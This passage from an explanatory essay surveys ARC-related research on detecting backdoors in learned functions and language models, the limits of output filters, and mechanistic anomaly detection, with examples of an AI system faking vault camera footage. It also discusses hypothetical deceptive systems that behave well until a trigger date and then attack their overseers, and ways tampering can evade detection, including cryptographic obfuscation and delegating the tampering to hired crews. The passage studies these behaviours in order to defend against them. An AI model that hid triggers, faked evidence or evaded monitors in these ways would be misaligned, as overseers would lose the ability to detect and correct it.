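The defender learns a fresh copy of the function from random examples and checks whether the copy gives the same output on the suspicious input. In the last row, the defender can use about 200,000 examples per copy. The chance that these include any input on which f and f* disagree is at most one in five, and the copy's error rate is at most 1,000 divided by 200,000, or 0.5%. Because a sample may still include such an input, the defender learns many copies from separate samples and takes a majority vote. In the first row, the defender would have to stop at about 200 examples to avoid the backdoor, which is far too few to learn a function from this class.

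A neural network's VC dimension is close to its number of parameters, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). So the theorem guarantees detection in a network with a billion parameters only if the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a billion. ARC considers this condition reasonable when the hidden behaviour arises in training. If the training set grows in proportion to the network, more common misbehaviour would show up repeatedly during training, and training would remove it.

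### When the defender has limited time

The predictor that gives these bounds takes exponential time, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical defence. In this field, an algorithm is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. A class is efficiently learnable if an efficient algorithm can take random labelled examples from any distribution and, with high probability, output a rule that is nearly always right.

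If a class of functions can be learned efficiently, it can also be defended efficiently, provided the backdoor is triggered rarely enough. The defender takes the same vote, but uses the efficient learner to make the copies. The converse is false, at least in a model where every program can consult a shared table of random bits. In that model, Christiano and colleagues describe a class that no efficient algorithm can learn, but where any two functions differ on about half the inputs, so the attacker has no valid backdoor to choose. In a variation, each function's description may also openly list one exception. The attacker can then plant a backdoor, but the defender only has to check whether the given input is the exception.

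The defender loses when functions can hide their exceptions. An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient program that rewrites a circuit (a network of logic gates) without changing its behaviour, so that no efficient observer can tell which of several equivalent circuits it started from. A puncturable pseudorandom function is a keyed function whose outputs look random. Its owner can alter the key so that it computes the output at every input except a chosen one. The true output at that input still looks random to anyone holding the altered key.

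Christiano and colleagues combine indistinguishability obfuscation with puncturable pseudorandom functions to prove that polynomial-size circuits, whose number of gates grows no faster than a power of the input length, are not efficiently defendable. The proof assumes that efficient indistinguishability obfuscators and one-way functions exist. Most cryptographers accept both assumptions. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and they are enough to build puncturable pseudorandom functions. The proof's backdoor changes the circuit's output on a single input, out of about 10<sup>30</sup> if inputs are 100 bits long. A defender with unlimited time would almost always detect the backdoor, but an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing.

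This theorem bears on Christiano's three claims about discriminators. For any one backdoored circuit, an efficient discriminator exists, because a program can compare each input with the trigger. The theorem rules out an efficient general method for building a good discriminator from the circuit alone, as Christiano expected in 2022. It doesn't rule out building one with advice, because the attacker's original key is short and would make the trigger easy to detect.

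### Catching a backdoor from how the output arises

Decision trees show that a defender can sometimes do better than relearn the function. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time and branches on its value until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. If all inputs are equally likely, each test halves the chance of reaching a given leaf, so only one input in 131,072 reaches a leaf that is 17 tests deep.

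Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender wants to win 99% of the time. The defender runs the tree once on the given input and rejects the input if it lands in a leaf that fewer than 1 in 100,000 inputs reach, which is a leaf at least 17 questions deep. There are at most 1,000 such leaves, so false alarms affect at most 1% of inputs.

The trigger is a random input, so it probably reaches a more common leaf in the original tree. If it also reached a more common leaf in the backdoored tree, more than one input in 10 billion would reach both leaves, and the trees would disagree on all of them. A backdoor that affects fewer inputs than that must therefore lie behind a long series of questions, where the defender rejects the trigger.

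This check takes about as long as running the tree once and uses no other inputs, so it is faster than any learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it examines how the function computes its output on this input. They have few other examples. A similar check for logical formulas, which looks for any gate receiving a combination of signals that is rare on random inputs, can miss a backdoor. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor on a single input in which every gate receives every combination at least one time in eight. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is active on the trigger and almost never otherwise, so a defender might have to simplify a formula before inspecting it.

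Another approach tries to limit the harm from hidden errors without detecting them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. For example, a program might add numbers modulo n but give wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. Each question now involves random numbers, so an error planted at x and y has no special effect. Repeating the procedure and taking the majority answer makes mistakes very unlikely.

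Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar guarantees for models when the true answers nearly follow a simple enough rule, such as a linear or polynomial function. The attacker may choose the input, which is more realistic than a random trigger. However, nobody has suggested that a polynomial function of a clip's pixels can approximate whether the diamond is still there.

### Filters that see only the output

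An evaluator that judges plans by their predicted footage has less information than the defender in the game, because it never sees inside the predictor. It resembles the filters that developers use to block harmful outputs from a language model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for every language model there is a second model, with a similar running time, whose outputs are harmful under some measure of harm. No efficient filter can tell the two models' outputs apart, even if it runs for longer than the model. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are messages that nobody can open without doing a set amount of computation.

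The proof constructs both the second model and the measure of harm. It therefore rules out a filter that is guaranteed to work for every model and every kind of harm, but leaves open how well a filter would work for an ordinary model and a familiar harm. Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. They are right that no filter can offer a universal guarantee, but the proof does not show that filters will fail in practice.

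Work from 2026 has similar limits. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, 2026) estimates that harmful outputs become rarer as filters use more computation, but that their rate levels off above zero. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) includes a theorem that output guards make infinitely many errors, but states that this sets no minimum on their average error rate, so the errors could be a tiny share of all cases. Even a tiny share can be too much for the vault, because the planner searches for those cases. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) avoids the hardness results by combining the probabilities that several models assign to an output instead of inspecting the output.

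### Do the theorems apply to trained networks?

The Alignment Research Center studied backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can behave differently later. The training process corresponds to the attacker. The analogy is awkward because an attacker with no restrictions always wins, and any particular restriction may be unrealistic.

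The encouraging theorems restrict the attacker too much. They assume a random trigger, but a deceptive system would choose its moment by careful reasoning, and the vault's planner finds fakes by searching for them. Relearning is also weak against tampering because the vault may have no honest original to recover, whereas in the game a fresh copy recovers the original function's output on the trigger. Copies of an accurate predictor would all forecast the same convincing footage, so their vote would be unanimous. ARC likewise expects that training a new model from scratch would recreate whatever made the first one deceptive.

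The discouraging theorems assume too powerful an attacker, one who designs the function's code. Nobody has shown that gradient descent obfuscates anything in the cryptographic sense, and ARC thinks it rather unlikely that ordinary training would produce such a precise construction. ARC takes a looser kind of obfuscation more seriously, because researchers still can't explain most of what trained networks do. A predictor that gave correct forecasts with no readable trace of the theft, as in the Fermat example, would be a problem even if nobody had deliberately obfuscated it.

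Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on what an attacker can hide through training. Suppose the attacker's secret rule for recognising triggers influences training only through the labels on examples. If training installs the rule, training is an efficient way to learn it. A defender with full access to the model and as many correctly labelled examples from the same distribution can therefore run the same procedure and recover the rule. It also follows that training cannot install a rule through labels alone if no efficient algorithm can learn that rule.

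Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. The easy rule depended on a single position, and the hard rule mixed all 16 in a way that is difficult to learn. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models applied the easy rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. On the hard rule, both sides stayed within two percentage points of guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

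The result makes cryptographic hiding look less likely when a rule comes from labelled data, but it assumes a supply of correctly labelled triggers, which the vault's owner lacks. In some of the experiments, defenders obtained labels by watching for the fixed phrase that the backdoored model produced when triggered, but a successful fake gives the vault's owner no such signal. Kaneko's theorem also doesn't cover rules that enter through the weights or the randomness of training, the routes that known cryptographic backdoors use.

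A developer has one advantage over the defender in the game, who receives a finished function with no history. The developer can record the training data, the random choices and every intermediate version of the weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares this record to the attacker's secret key. It hopes to use the record by monitoring training for new structure as it forms, a plan described in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. No theorem yet shows that such a record is enough. ARC has proposed versions of the game that would test the idea by giving the defender a trace of the attacker's computation. Another proposed version would let the attacker choose any trigger with some property that takes a lot of computation to check. This is closer to the vault, where the owner can confirm a theft only by opening the door.

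## Can an explanation of normal behaviour reveal tampering?

The decision-tree defence recognises a backdoor from the way the tree reaches its output, without seeing an example of the backdoor. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to do something similar for the vault. The owner would find out why the predictor normally forecasts a safe diamond, then check whether a new forecast of this kind arises for the same reason. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. The owner would need only a trusted set and a good explanation of what the predictor does on it, without labelled fakes or a definition of tampering.

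### Explaining a safe diamond

On the trusted set, where overseers know that nobody tampered, the predictor often forecasts footage of a safe diamond. Such footage is a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels must form the image of a stone, views from different camera angles must be consistent, and the stone must keep its shape and position from frame to frame. The owner wants to know why the predictor's computation produces that pattern so often on these inputs.

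Training rewarded accurate forecasts, and real diamonds tend to stay where they are, which is one explanation of why a predictor forecasts that they will. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants a different kind of explanation, one that derives this pattern from the weights and the usual inputs, because after training the weights alone determine what the predictor does. The explanation would vary between predictors. One predictor might treat objects as basic, with persistence built in as an assumption. Another might simulate light reflecting off atoms, so that persistence follows from the forces that hold a solid together. Nobody expects to prove that diamonds persist in a simulation that complicated, so ARC would accept a heuristic explanation, which is a non-rigorous argument that remains open to revision.

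Now the predictor forecasts that the diamond will be safe under a new plan, and the owner checks whether the explanation still applies. Suppose the explanation is that the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same undisturbed atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a glass replica between two frames, the picture stays the same only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. If the thief loops the feed, the image no longer comes from light in the room.

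Even a replica that matched the diamond atom for atom would fail the check. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because they withstand small disturbances, but the theft was an enormous disturbance that somebody engineered to end in the same arrangement. ARC suggests that if the diamond still appears on camera for the normal reason after an action, it may be sensible to say that the action did not steal it.

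### Unusual inputs and unusual mechanisms

Ordinary anomaly detection checks whether something is unusual, not whether it happened for an unusual reason. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Mark Xu of ARC gives the example of a factory that measures its widgets and rejects any that are several standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. The same method could reject plans or footage that look odd, but it would be little use against a successful fake, whose footage looks ordinary.

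In ARC's general version, f is a function that combines a model with a question about its output. For the vault, f(x) is 1 if the predictor forecasts a safe diamond on input x, and 0 if it doesn't. E[f] is the average of f on the trusted set, and x* is a new input. The task is to determine how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] comes from the same reasons that make f vary on the trusted set.

Suppose the diamond stays in half of the trusted cases and a thief takes it in full view in the other half, so E[f] is 0.5. For a new plan, f(x*) = 1, which is 0.5 above the average. The normal reasons account for all of that difference if the forecast depends on the diamond staying, and for none of it if the forecast depends on a looped recording.

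A model may handle a strange input in a normal way. In one of Xu's examples, a model that has learned to add small numbers uses the same algorithm on larger numbers than it has ever received, so there is nothing to flag. A model may also handle an ordinary input in an abnormal way. Xu and Filan discuss an AI system that checks every day whether it is still before day 50, behaves well until then, and attacks people afterwards. If training ends on day 40, any explanation of the good behaviour must include the claim that this check always succeeds. The claim becomes false on day 50, which is grounds for an alarm even if nobody knows what the system will do next.

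### One glider or two

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through a case simple enough to calculate. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. In this case, scientists can see only two sensors, A and B, which lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its cell is live.

Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps. The scientists find that this happens on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. They suspect that some object travels from A to B and call it a "glider", but they don't know what it looks like.

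Suppose a model is trained to generate realistic sensor records, and does so by filling a grid at random with 10% of its cells live, running the rules for 1,000 steps, and outputting what the two sensors would report. A crude explanation of its behaviour treats all cells as independent. This gives an estimate of about 5% of cells live after one step and 0.75% after two, but it predicts no connection between A and B, so it doesn't explain the coincidences.

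A better explanation adds a sequence of events. The random starting grid contains a glider with a probability of about 0.004% per cell. Most of the grid soon empties, so the glider probably meets no debris. If it is on the right diagonal, the rules move it through A and, 100 steps later, through B. This explanation predicts the A-B pattern on about 0.004% of steps, 40 times the independent estimate but less than half the true rate.

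The explanation assumes that, in each case, a glider appears and nothing gets in its way. The scientists can check both assumptions in a new case by looking in the model's grid. Suppose one glider passes through A and hits debris, and another reaches B exactly 100 steps after the first passed A. The sensors give the same readings as they would for a single glider, but nothing travelled from A to B, so the explanation fails. The scientists can tell this without having seen two gliders timed to look like one.

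In a version the Alignment Research Center proposed as an experiment, an agent can insert gliders at the edge of a 100-by-100 grid. The sensors are 50 cells apart, so a glider takes 200 steps to travel between them. The honest plan is to clear the debris and send one glider along the diagonal, and the fake is to send two gliders with the right timing.

### When there are several reasons

A realistic explanation would include many ways for the A-B pattern to arise. For example, a small pattern called an acorn might grow until it set off both sensors. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation between A and B, and acorns for the other 0.01%. The explanation doesn't identify which reason the scientists care about.

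ARC proposes choosing a threshold, say 99.9%, and searching for a part of the explanation that accounts for at least that much of the correlation in training but not for the new case. If the search finds one, the new case is suspect. An acorn is suspect because the scientists can leave acorns out and still explain 99.99% of the correlation, whereas a glider is not, because they could explain almost none of it without gliders.

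The vault's owner would choose a small number ε, larger than the share of trusted cases in which tampering might have gone unnoticed. A new plan passes only if every part of the explanation that covers at least 1 − ε of the normal behaviour also covers the plan. This allows for a little tampering in the trusted set, but the test then can't distinguish rare honest reasons from rare fakes. If a billion equally common mechanisms kept diamonds in place and ε were one in a billion, the owner could leave any one of them out of the explanation and still cover 1 − ε of the normal behaviour, so every honest plan would be suspect. ARC considers this manageable, since the owner could reduce ε or ask for plans whose reasons occur in the normal proportions.

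A more serious problem is that every new case has some feature that was rare in training. Suppose cell 33,004 is live in the new case and was almost never live before. Somebody could split the explanation into "gliders cross when that cell is live" and "gliders cross when it is dead", then drop the half that covers the new case. Doing this would make every case suspect. ARC hopes to prevent it by allowing only parts of the original explanation, which does not refer to cell 33,004. This restriction would also help with dates. A new year should not raise an alarm if the explanation does not depend on the year, but day 50 should, because the explanation depends on the check. Whether the restriction can be made precise depends on how researchers formalise explanations.

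### New events that are harmless

Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any trusted case. The normal explanation of the footage is then that nobody disturbed the diamond. If a thief arrives and the AI system stops him with a clever defence, that explanation no longer applies. It also would not apply if the system faked the feed, so the detector might flag both. In the Game of Life, a "glider gun" that produces a stream of gliders causes the same problem. Each glider really travels from A to B, but the normal explanation is that gliders form by chance in the starting grid.

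In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), former ARC researcher David Matolcsi imagines a thief who sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond. The AI system builds its own swarm to shoot them down, and the diamond falls back into place. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any method could treat this defence as the usual reason for a safe diamond while treating a faked feed as unusual. ARC recommends his series of posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans.

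By Matolcsi's account, his colleagues agreed that a detector based only on a trusted set would sometimes raise false alarms over extraordinary events. He expected false alarms constantly, even when a thief brought a different kind of drill, while the others thought only stranger events would cause them. He also doubted that the disagreement meant much, because nobody had an algorithm whose false alarms they could predict.

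False alarms matter less when the work is routine. Xu notes that if new cases come from the same distribution as a trusted set of a million, mechanisms missing from the set should turn up only about once in a million cases. The owner can investigate each alarm and add harmless cases to the set. This is a reasonable way to supervise a system that does familiar work, but it works poorly for the vault because the planner doesn't sample plans from the trusted distribution. The owner may also be unable to tell whether an unfamiliar plan is a brilliant defence or a fake.

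Describing the normal reason more broadly would reduce false alarms, but it could also hide real betrayals. An AI system might behave well in training because this helps it gain power later. Matolcsi argues that if such a system then attacks its overseers, it does so for its usual reason, since it has always done whatever best serves its long-term power. The attack therefore goes unnoticed under a broad description of that reason ("it does what helps it gain power") but not under a narrow one ("it answers honestly because the check says day 40").

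### Looking for the common cause

Filan asked about a devil who will leave the diamond alone only if the AI system beats him at chess. Xu answered that the diamond may remain in the vault for any reason, as long as it appears on camera for the normal reason. Winning at chess is a new way to protect a diamond, but light still reflects off the stone and into the lens as usual. The owner therefore needs to apply the test only to the steps between the diamond and the camera, not to whatever kept the diamond in the vault.

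A second sensor might help locate the diamond in this chain of causes. Xu imagines a camera and a scale, with a diamond present in half the trusted cases. Each sensor reports a diamond half the time. If the sensors were unrelated, both would do so together in 25% of cases, but they actually do so in 50%, because the diamond causes both readings. ARC proposes to define "the diamond is there" as the latest common cause of the two readings. The test for a new plan has three steps:

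1. Consider every part of the explanation that accounts for nearly all the agreement between the sensors on the trusted set.
2. Keep only those parts that also account for each sensor's reading on the new plan, taken separately.
3. Flag the plan if any remaining part fails to account for the two readings occurring together.

Xu illustrates this with five levers that each cost $1 to pull. The first three together build a wall that stops the thief. The fourth makes one sensor report a diamond, and the fifth does the same to the other sensor. A planner that looks for the cheapest way to turn on both sensors will spend $2 on the fourth and fifth levers rather than $3 on the wall.

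If the planner builds the wall, any explanation of the separate readings has to include that the wall kept the diamond in place. To explain the agreement on the trusted set, the explanation already has to include that a diamond turns on both sensors. The two readings therefore have a common explanation, and the plan passes even though nobody has built a wall before. If the planner pulls the fourth and fifth levers instead, the explanation can account for each reading by a separate fault. Two faults at once were so rare on the trusted set that the explanation can leave out their joint effect, so the plan is suspect.

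It is strange to explain each of two sensor readings but not the two together. The test makes sense only if an explanation can leave out some logical consequences of its parts. ARC admits that it is unclear what a correlation between two sensors means in a single case, though it thinks it can define this in one simple scheme for calculating explanations.

Filan raises another difficulty. If a competent AI system wants both sensors to report a diamond, that intention is a common cause of both readings. Xu replies that the intention alone isn't an explanation, because an explanation has to describe how the system's actions affect each sensor, but he says this part of the theory is confusing. The choice of sensors also matters. Two screens connected to one camera always agree, and the latest common cause of their agreement is the camera's signal, so a fake signal would pass the test.

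ARC applies this way of defining things by their causes to strawberries, whose colour, shape, seeds and flavour normally occur together. A strawberry picked in a field by a robot should count, provided the test can ignore the unusual way it reached the plate. A laboratory imitation doesn't count and, more surprisingly, neither does an atom-for-atom replica, because a copying machine caused its properties to occur together. ARC thinks this is the right result, since somebody who asks an AI system for transport would not want it to kill them and build a perfect copy at the destination. People who think a perfect copy is the same person may disagree, but in the vault case the definition gives the answer the owner wants.

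### Using a slow model as the standard

ARC often studies a simpler problem called safe distillation, in which anomalies have an exact definition. Suppose developers have a trusted model T that reasons at length before it answers. They train a faster model U to give the same answers, but worry that U will behave badly after training. An anomaly is any case where U's answer differs from the one T would give. Checking this directly would mean running T, but a detector should report anomalies while running about as fast as U.

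Such a detector seems possible in principle. U learned to give T's answers, so it should contain the information needed to predict those answers, even when it answers differently. The difficulty is finding that information. According to Matolcsi, the rough plan was to match parts of U with parts of T that do the same job, and he is very pessimistic about it.

His extreme example is chess. T could be a search that examines every possible continuation, and U a strong neural network that chooses moves without searching. The two often agree, but it's hard to imagine which parts of the network would correspond to steps in the search. He thinks more realistic cases are little better, such as when T writes out long chains of reasoning and U answers immediately. If T can also search the web or consult people, the agreement between the models depends partly on facts about the world, which nobody can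 derive from the weights of either model.

A reply from ARC's side to the first post in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* accepts that work remains on separating what a system learns about its data from how its computation works. But it argues that the distinction is now fairly clear and that purely computational systems are a clean problem to start with. This is a fair answer to the worry about web searches, but it does not help with the chess example, which is already purely computational.

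### Half-finished tampering

ARC's later idea for telling harmless novelties from fakes relies on what happens when somebody carries out only half of a plan. If the plan was to fake two cameras, the cameras will contradict each other. If it was an honest plan to protect the diamond, it may fail, but the cameras will still agree about what happened.

Suppose an honest plan has two actions, bolting the door and barring the window, and a thief will get in if either is open. A tampering plan also has two actions, each faking one camera, while the thief takes the diamond. The owner uses the predictor to find out what the cameras would show if some of the actions were missing.

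| Actions kept | Honest plan | Tampering plan |
|---|---|---|
| Both | diamond on both cameras | diamond on both cameras |
| Only the first | empty pedestal on both | diamond on camera 1, empty pedestal on camera 2 |
| Only the second | empty pedestal on both | empty pedestal on camera 1, diamond on camera 2 |
| Neither | empty pedestal on both | empty pedestal on both |

The complete plans look identical, but only the tampering plan produces contradictory camera footage when an action is missing. This test doesn't depend on whether bolts or bars appeared in the trusted set. A nanobot defence could also pass, as long as carrying out half of it let the thief succeed without making the footage contradictory. Matolcsi calls the idea clever and thinks it could sometimes be useful, but he has several doubts.

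One problem is that a plan with 100 actions has about 10<sup>30</sup> subsets, far too many to try. Matolcsi isn't very worried, because he expects that a more efficient search would probably work, and simple cases support this. Suppose a plan has 20 preparatory actions, all needed to fake either of two cameras, followed by one action to fake each camera. Only about one random subset in two million keeps all the preparation and exactly one fake, but removing one action at a time would expose the plan after at most 22 forecasts.

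A careful tamperer could make the search harder. In ARC's counterexample to looking for near misses, the machine installs a device that shuts it down if it deviates from its next 50,000 planned actions. The owner would then have to remove both the step that installs the device and one of the fakes. Even if each fake took only one action, searching all pairs of actions would take about 1.25 billion forecasts.

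Delegated tampering is a bigger problem for the proposal. If the AI system pays a skilled crew to fake both cameras, the payment may be its only relevant action. Both cameras then show a diamond if it pays and an empty pedestal if it doesn't, so no subset of the system's own actions makes them disagree. The same is true if it builds another AI system to do the work.

As Matolcsi understands it, ARC would then remove parts of the explanation instead of physical actions. The explanation would say that the crew fakes camera 1 and that the crew fakes camera 2, and removing either statement would produce a contradiction. This requires an explanation that mentions each camera, so the difficulty Filan raised about intentions applies here too. A less detailed explanation, such as "The crew wanted the footage to look good, and the crew is competent", would cover both cameras at once.

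It is also unclear what removing part of an explanation means for an honest plan. A bolted door works partly because gravity stays constant, and Matolcsi says he has no idea whether the predicted footage would still be coherent if someone deleted that fact from the explanation. He allows that he may have misunderstood the proposal, and that ARC may have a version based on explanations that he never understood.

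The test can also flag an honest system for tampering done by a thief. Suppose the AI system protects the diamond and both cameras from a thief who wants to steal the diamond and hide the theft. Removing the actions that protect the diamond and camera 1 lets the thief take the diamond and fake camera 1's image, while camera 2 shows an empty pedestal. The cameras disagree because the thief tampered, but the test flags the AI system's plan. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution.

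The test may not need an explanation of normal behaviour even where it works. If plans were written in English, the owner could delete sentences and ask the predictor for another forecast. If they were in a code no human understands, he could delete or alter parts of the input and look for contradictory footage. Matolcsi considers such experiments and adding noise to a model's internal activity very promising, but sees little connection between them and ARC's work on explanations. An owner could therefore try them before that work is finished.

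### The state of the idea in 2026

In 2022 ARC expected significant progress within six months on formalising explanations and on checking whether an explanation accounts for a given case. It was less confident about finding the explanations. Xu was more cautious in 2023, telling Filan that the approach would most likely yield nothing, though he thought that if it worked, it would probably handle new situations as well as familiar ones.

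In June 2026, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), speaking only for himself, said that nobody had turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone produced serious evidence for it. He could not explain how the method would work and didn't think anyone else at ARC could either. Many colleagues remained optimistic, but ARC had mostly set the work aside for the time being, and he listed it as an optional part of ARC's plan. He still thought a working version would solve reward hacking, since it could distinguish a world that looks good because it is good from one where somebody had hacked the cameras.

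Christiano still thought the idea could work when he became ARC's executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he writes that explanations of the patterns people observe should help developers define a training objective by the causes of those patterns. A developer could then reward the presence of the diamond that normally causes the footage, instead of the footage itself. ARC had not developed this recently because Christiano expected finding explanations at all to be the main obstacle. When a reader asked how an objective would keep its intended meaning, he said he had some thoughts about why this approach to the diamond should work, but they were "far from a complete story".

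Christiano estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models efficiently and use them to predict behaviour. They do not include defining the diamond, but he thinks achieving them would still help a great deal. A developer could estimate how likely it is that an incident would look terrible if people investigated it, and that estimate should rise sharply when a model begins trying to take over. For a takeover that an investigation would miss, Christiano says, researchers would still need a way to refer to the causes of their observations.

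## Can such explanations be found for trained networks?

To check that a forecast arose for the normal reason, the vault's owner needs an explanation of the normal forecasts. Nobody can yet write one for a large trained network. ARC hopes to find heuristic explanations, modelled on the arguments mathematicians use when they can't find a proof.

### Presuming independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes a rule behind many of these arguments. If we know nothing about how two quantities X and Y are related, we should estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y, and revise that estimate only if we notice a connection between them.

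The main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. There are 78,498 primes below a million, so a random number in that range has about a 7.85% chance of being prime. If x and x + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime about 0.616% of the time, which gives about 6,160 pairs.

But every prime above 2 is odd, and if x is odd then so is x + 2, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate by a quarter, because if x is not a multiple of 3, the chance that x + 2 is also not a multiple of 3 is 1/2 instead of 2/3. Other primes make smaller corrections.

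| Connections included so far | Estimated twin primes below a million |
|---|---|
| None | 6,160 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 12,320 |
| Divisibility by 3 | 9,240 |
| Divisibility by 5 | 8,670 |
| Divisibility by all other primes | 8,140 |

The true number is 8,169, and the argument gets close without counting any twin primes. The glider calculation works the same way. It treats cells as independent and then corrects for a pattern that moves between them.

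Such estimates can also be completely wrong. The same rule gives about 6,160 pairs of primes that differ by 1, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

Christiano and colleagues want a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess of the quantity's value. They call it a heuristic estimator. Unlike a proof checker, which accepts nothing until it receives a valid proof, it always gives an answer and revises it as arguments arrive. They list six properties it should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, and irrelevant arguments should not affect the estimate. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six properties.

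They don't require every valid argument to improve the estimate. In the table, noticing that twin primes are odd changes the estimate from 25% too low to 51% too high. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a further requirement, that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

Even a perfect estimator needs an explanation of the predictor's behaviour as input, so it would be no use to the vault's owner if no explanation existed. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For instance, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, he would expect somebody to be able to say why.

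The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, which Eric Neyman wrote in 2025, turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. In a reversible circuit, every gate sends different inputs to different outputs, so the whole circuit just rearranges the possible strings of bits. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture says that there is a polynomial-time program V, the verifier, which receives C and a string π, the advice, such that:

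- for every C with property P, there is a π whose length is polynomial in the size of C, such that V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

A circuit is very unlikely to have property P by chance. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit rearranged strings at random, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should. The chance that none does is around 10<sup>−445</sup>. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that every other circuit with the property also has a reason for it, which a short piece of advice can convey to the verifier.

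Neyman first considered circuits that output 1 on every input. That version was too easy, because a verifier could just try a few random inputs, without any advice. With property P, a single exception among an enormous number of inputs breaks the pattern, and sampling may never find it.

The advice does not have to be a proof, since the verifier is allowed to wrongly accept up to 1% of random circuits. If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. NP = coNP would mean, roughly, that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none.

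Random weights would also almost never produce a trained network's accuracy. If such striking behaviour could lack any short explanation, a predictor might forecast diamonds correctly for no reason that anyone could write down, and the owner would have nothing to compare a new plan with. ARC says that if the conjecture is false, it may lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction. If the conjecture is true, that would be of limited help, because the verifier might use advice that doesn't describe the circuit's structure, and the conjecture provides no way to find the advice.

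Later work has extended the conjecture without settling it. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) argues that a slightly weakened form implies arbitrarily stronger ones, given a plausible extra assumption. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes a version for random neural networks, which are closer to what ARC cares about. Using an approximation, Dunbar and Aaronson find that very wide random networks behave like random functions if each neuron applies a non-linear function that averages zero on normally distributed inputs. They are agnostic about whether their version is true.

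David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, finds the informal principle dubious. He points to the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of 4 there is a square grid of that size, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues could not find a simple argument for it. ARC therefore has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that there is a simple reason that nobody has found.

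### Competing with sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a target that is easier to test. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs and average the results. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes that an estimator based on the network's structure can always do at least as well, which it calls the matching sampling principle.

In the formal version, M<sub>θ</sub>(c, x) is the output of a network with weights θ on a context c and an input x. For every architecture M there should be an estimator, and for every θ an explanation π not much longer than θ, with three properties for every error tolerance ε:

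- The estimator takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- On average over random contexts, its squared error in estimating the mean output over x is at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is what 1/ε² random samples would achieve.
- It is "mechanistic".

The contexts are there to prevent cheating. If there were only one average to estimate, π could just state the answer.

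ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the idea is that the estimator never extrapolates from tested inputs to untested ones. Suppose a network's structure suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs tested, out of 2<sup>n</sup> possible inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average, while a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2<sup>n</sup> unless π explained why the other inputs also give 1. This matters because a deceptive model may behave well on every input that people try.

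Structure can also reveal events too rare to find by sampling. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Finding a catastrophe by sampling would take around 10<sup>18</sup> runs, but somebody who knew the three conditions could estimate each chance from about a million runs and multiply the results. This might reveal a rare form of tampering before a planner found it. The calculation still needs a detector that recognises catastrophes, and a capable model might fool it. ARC treats this as a separate problem.

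### Propagating a distribution through a network

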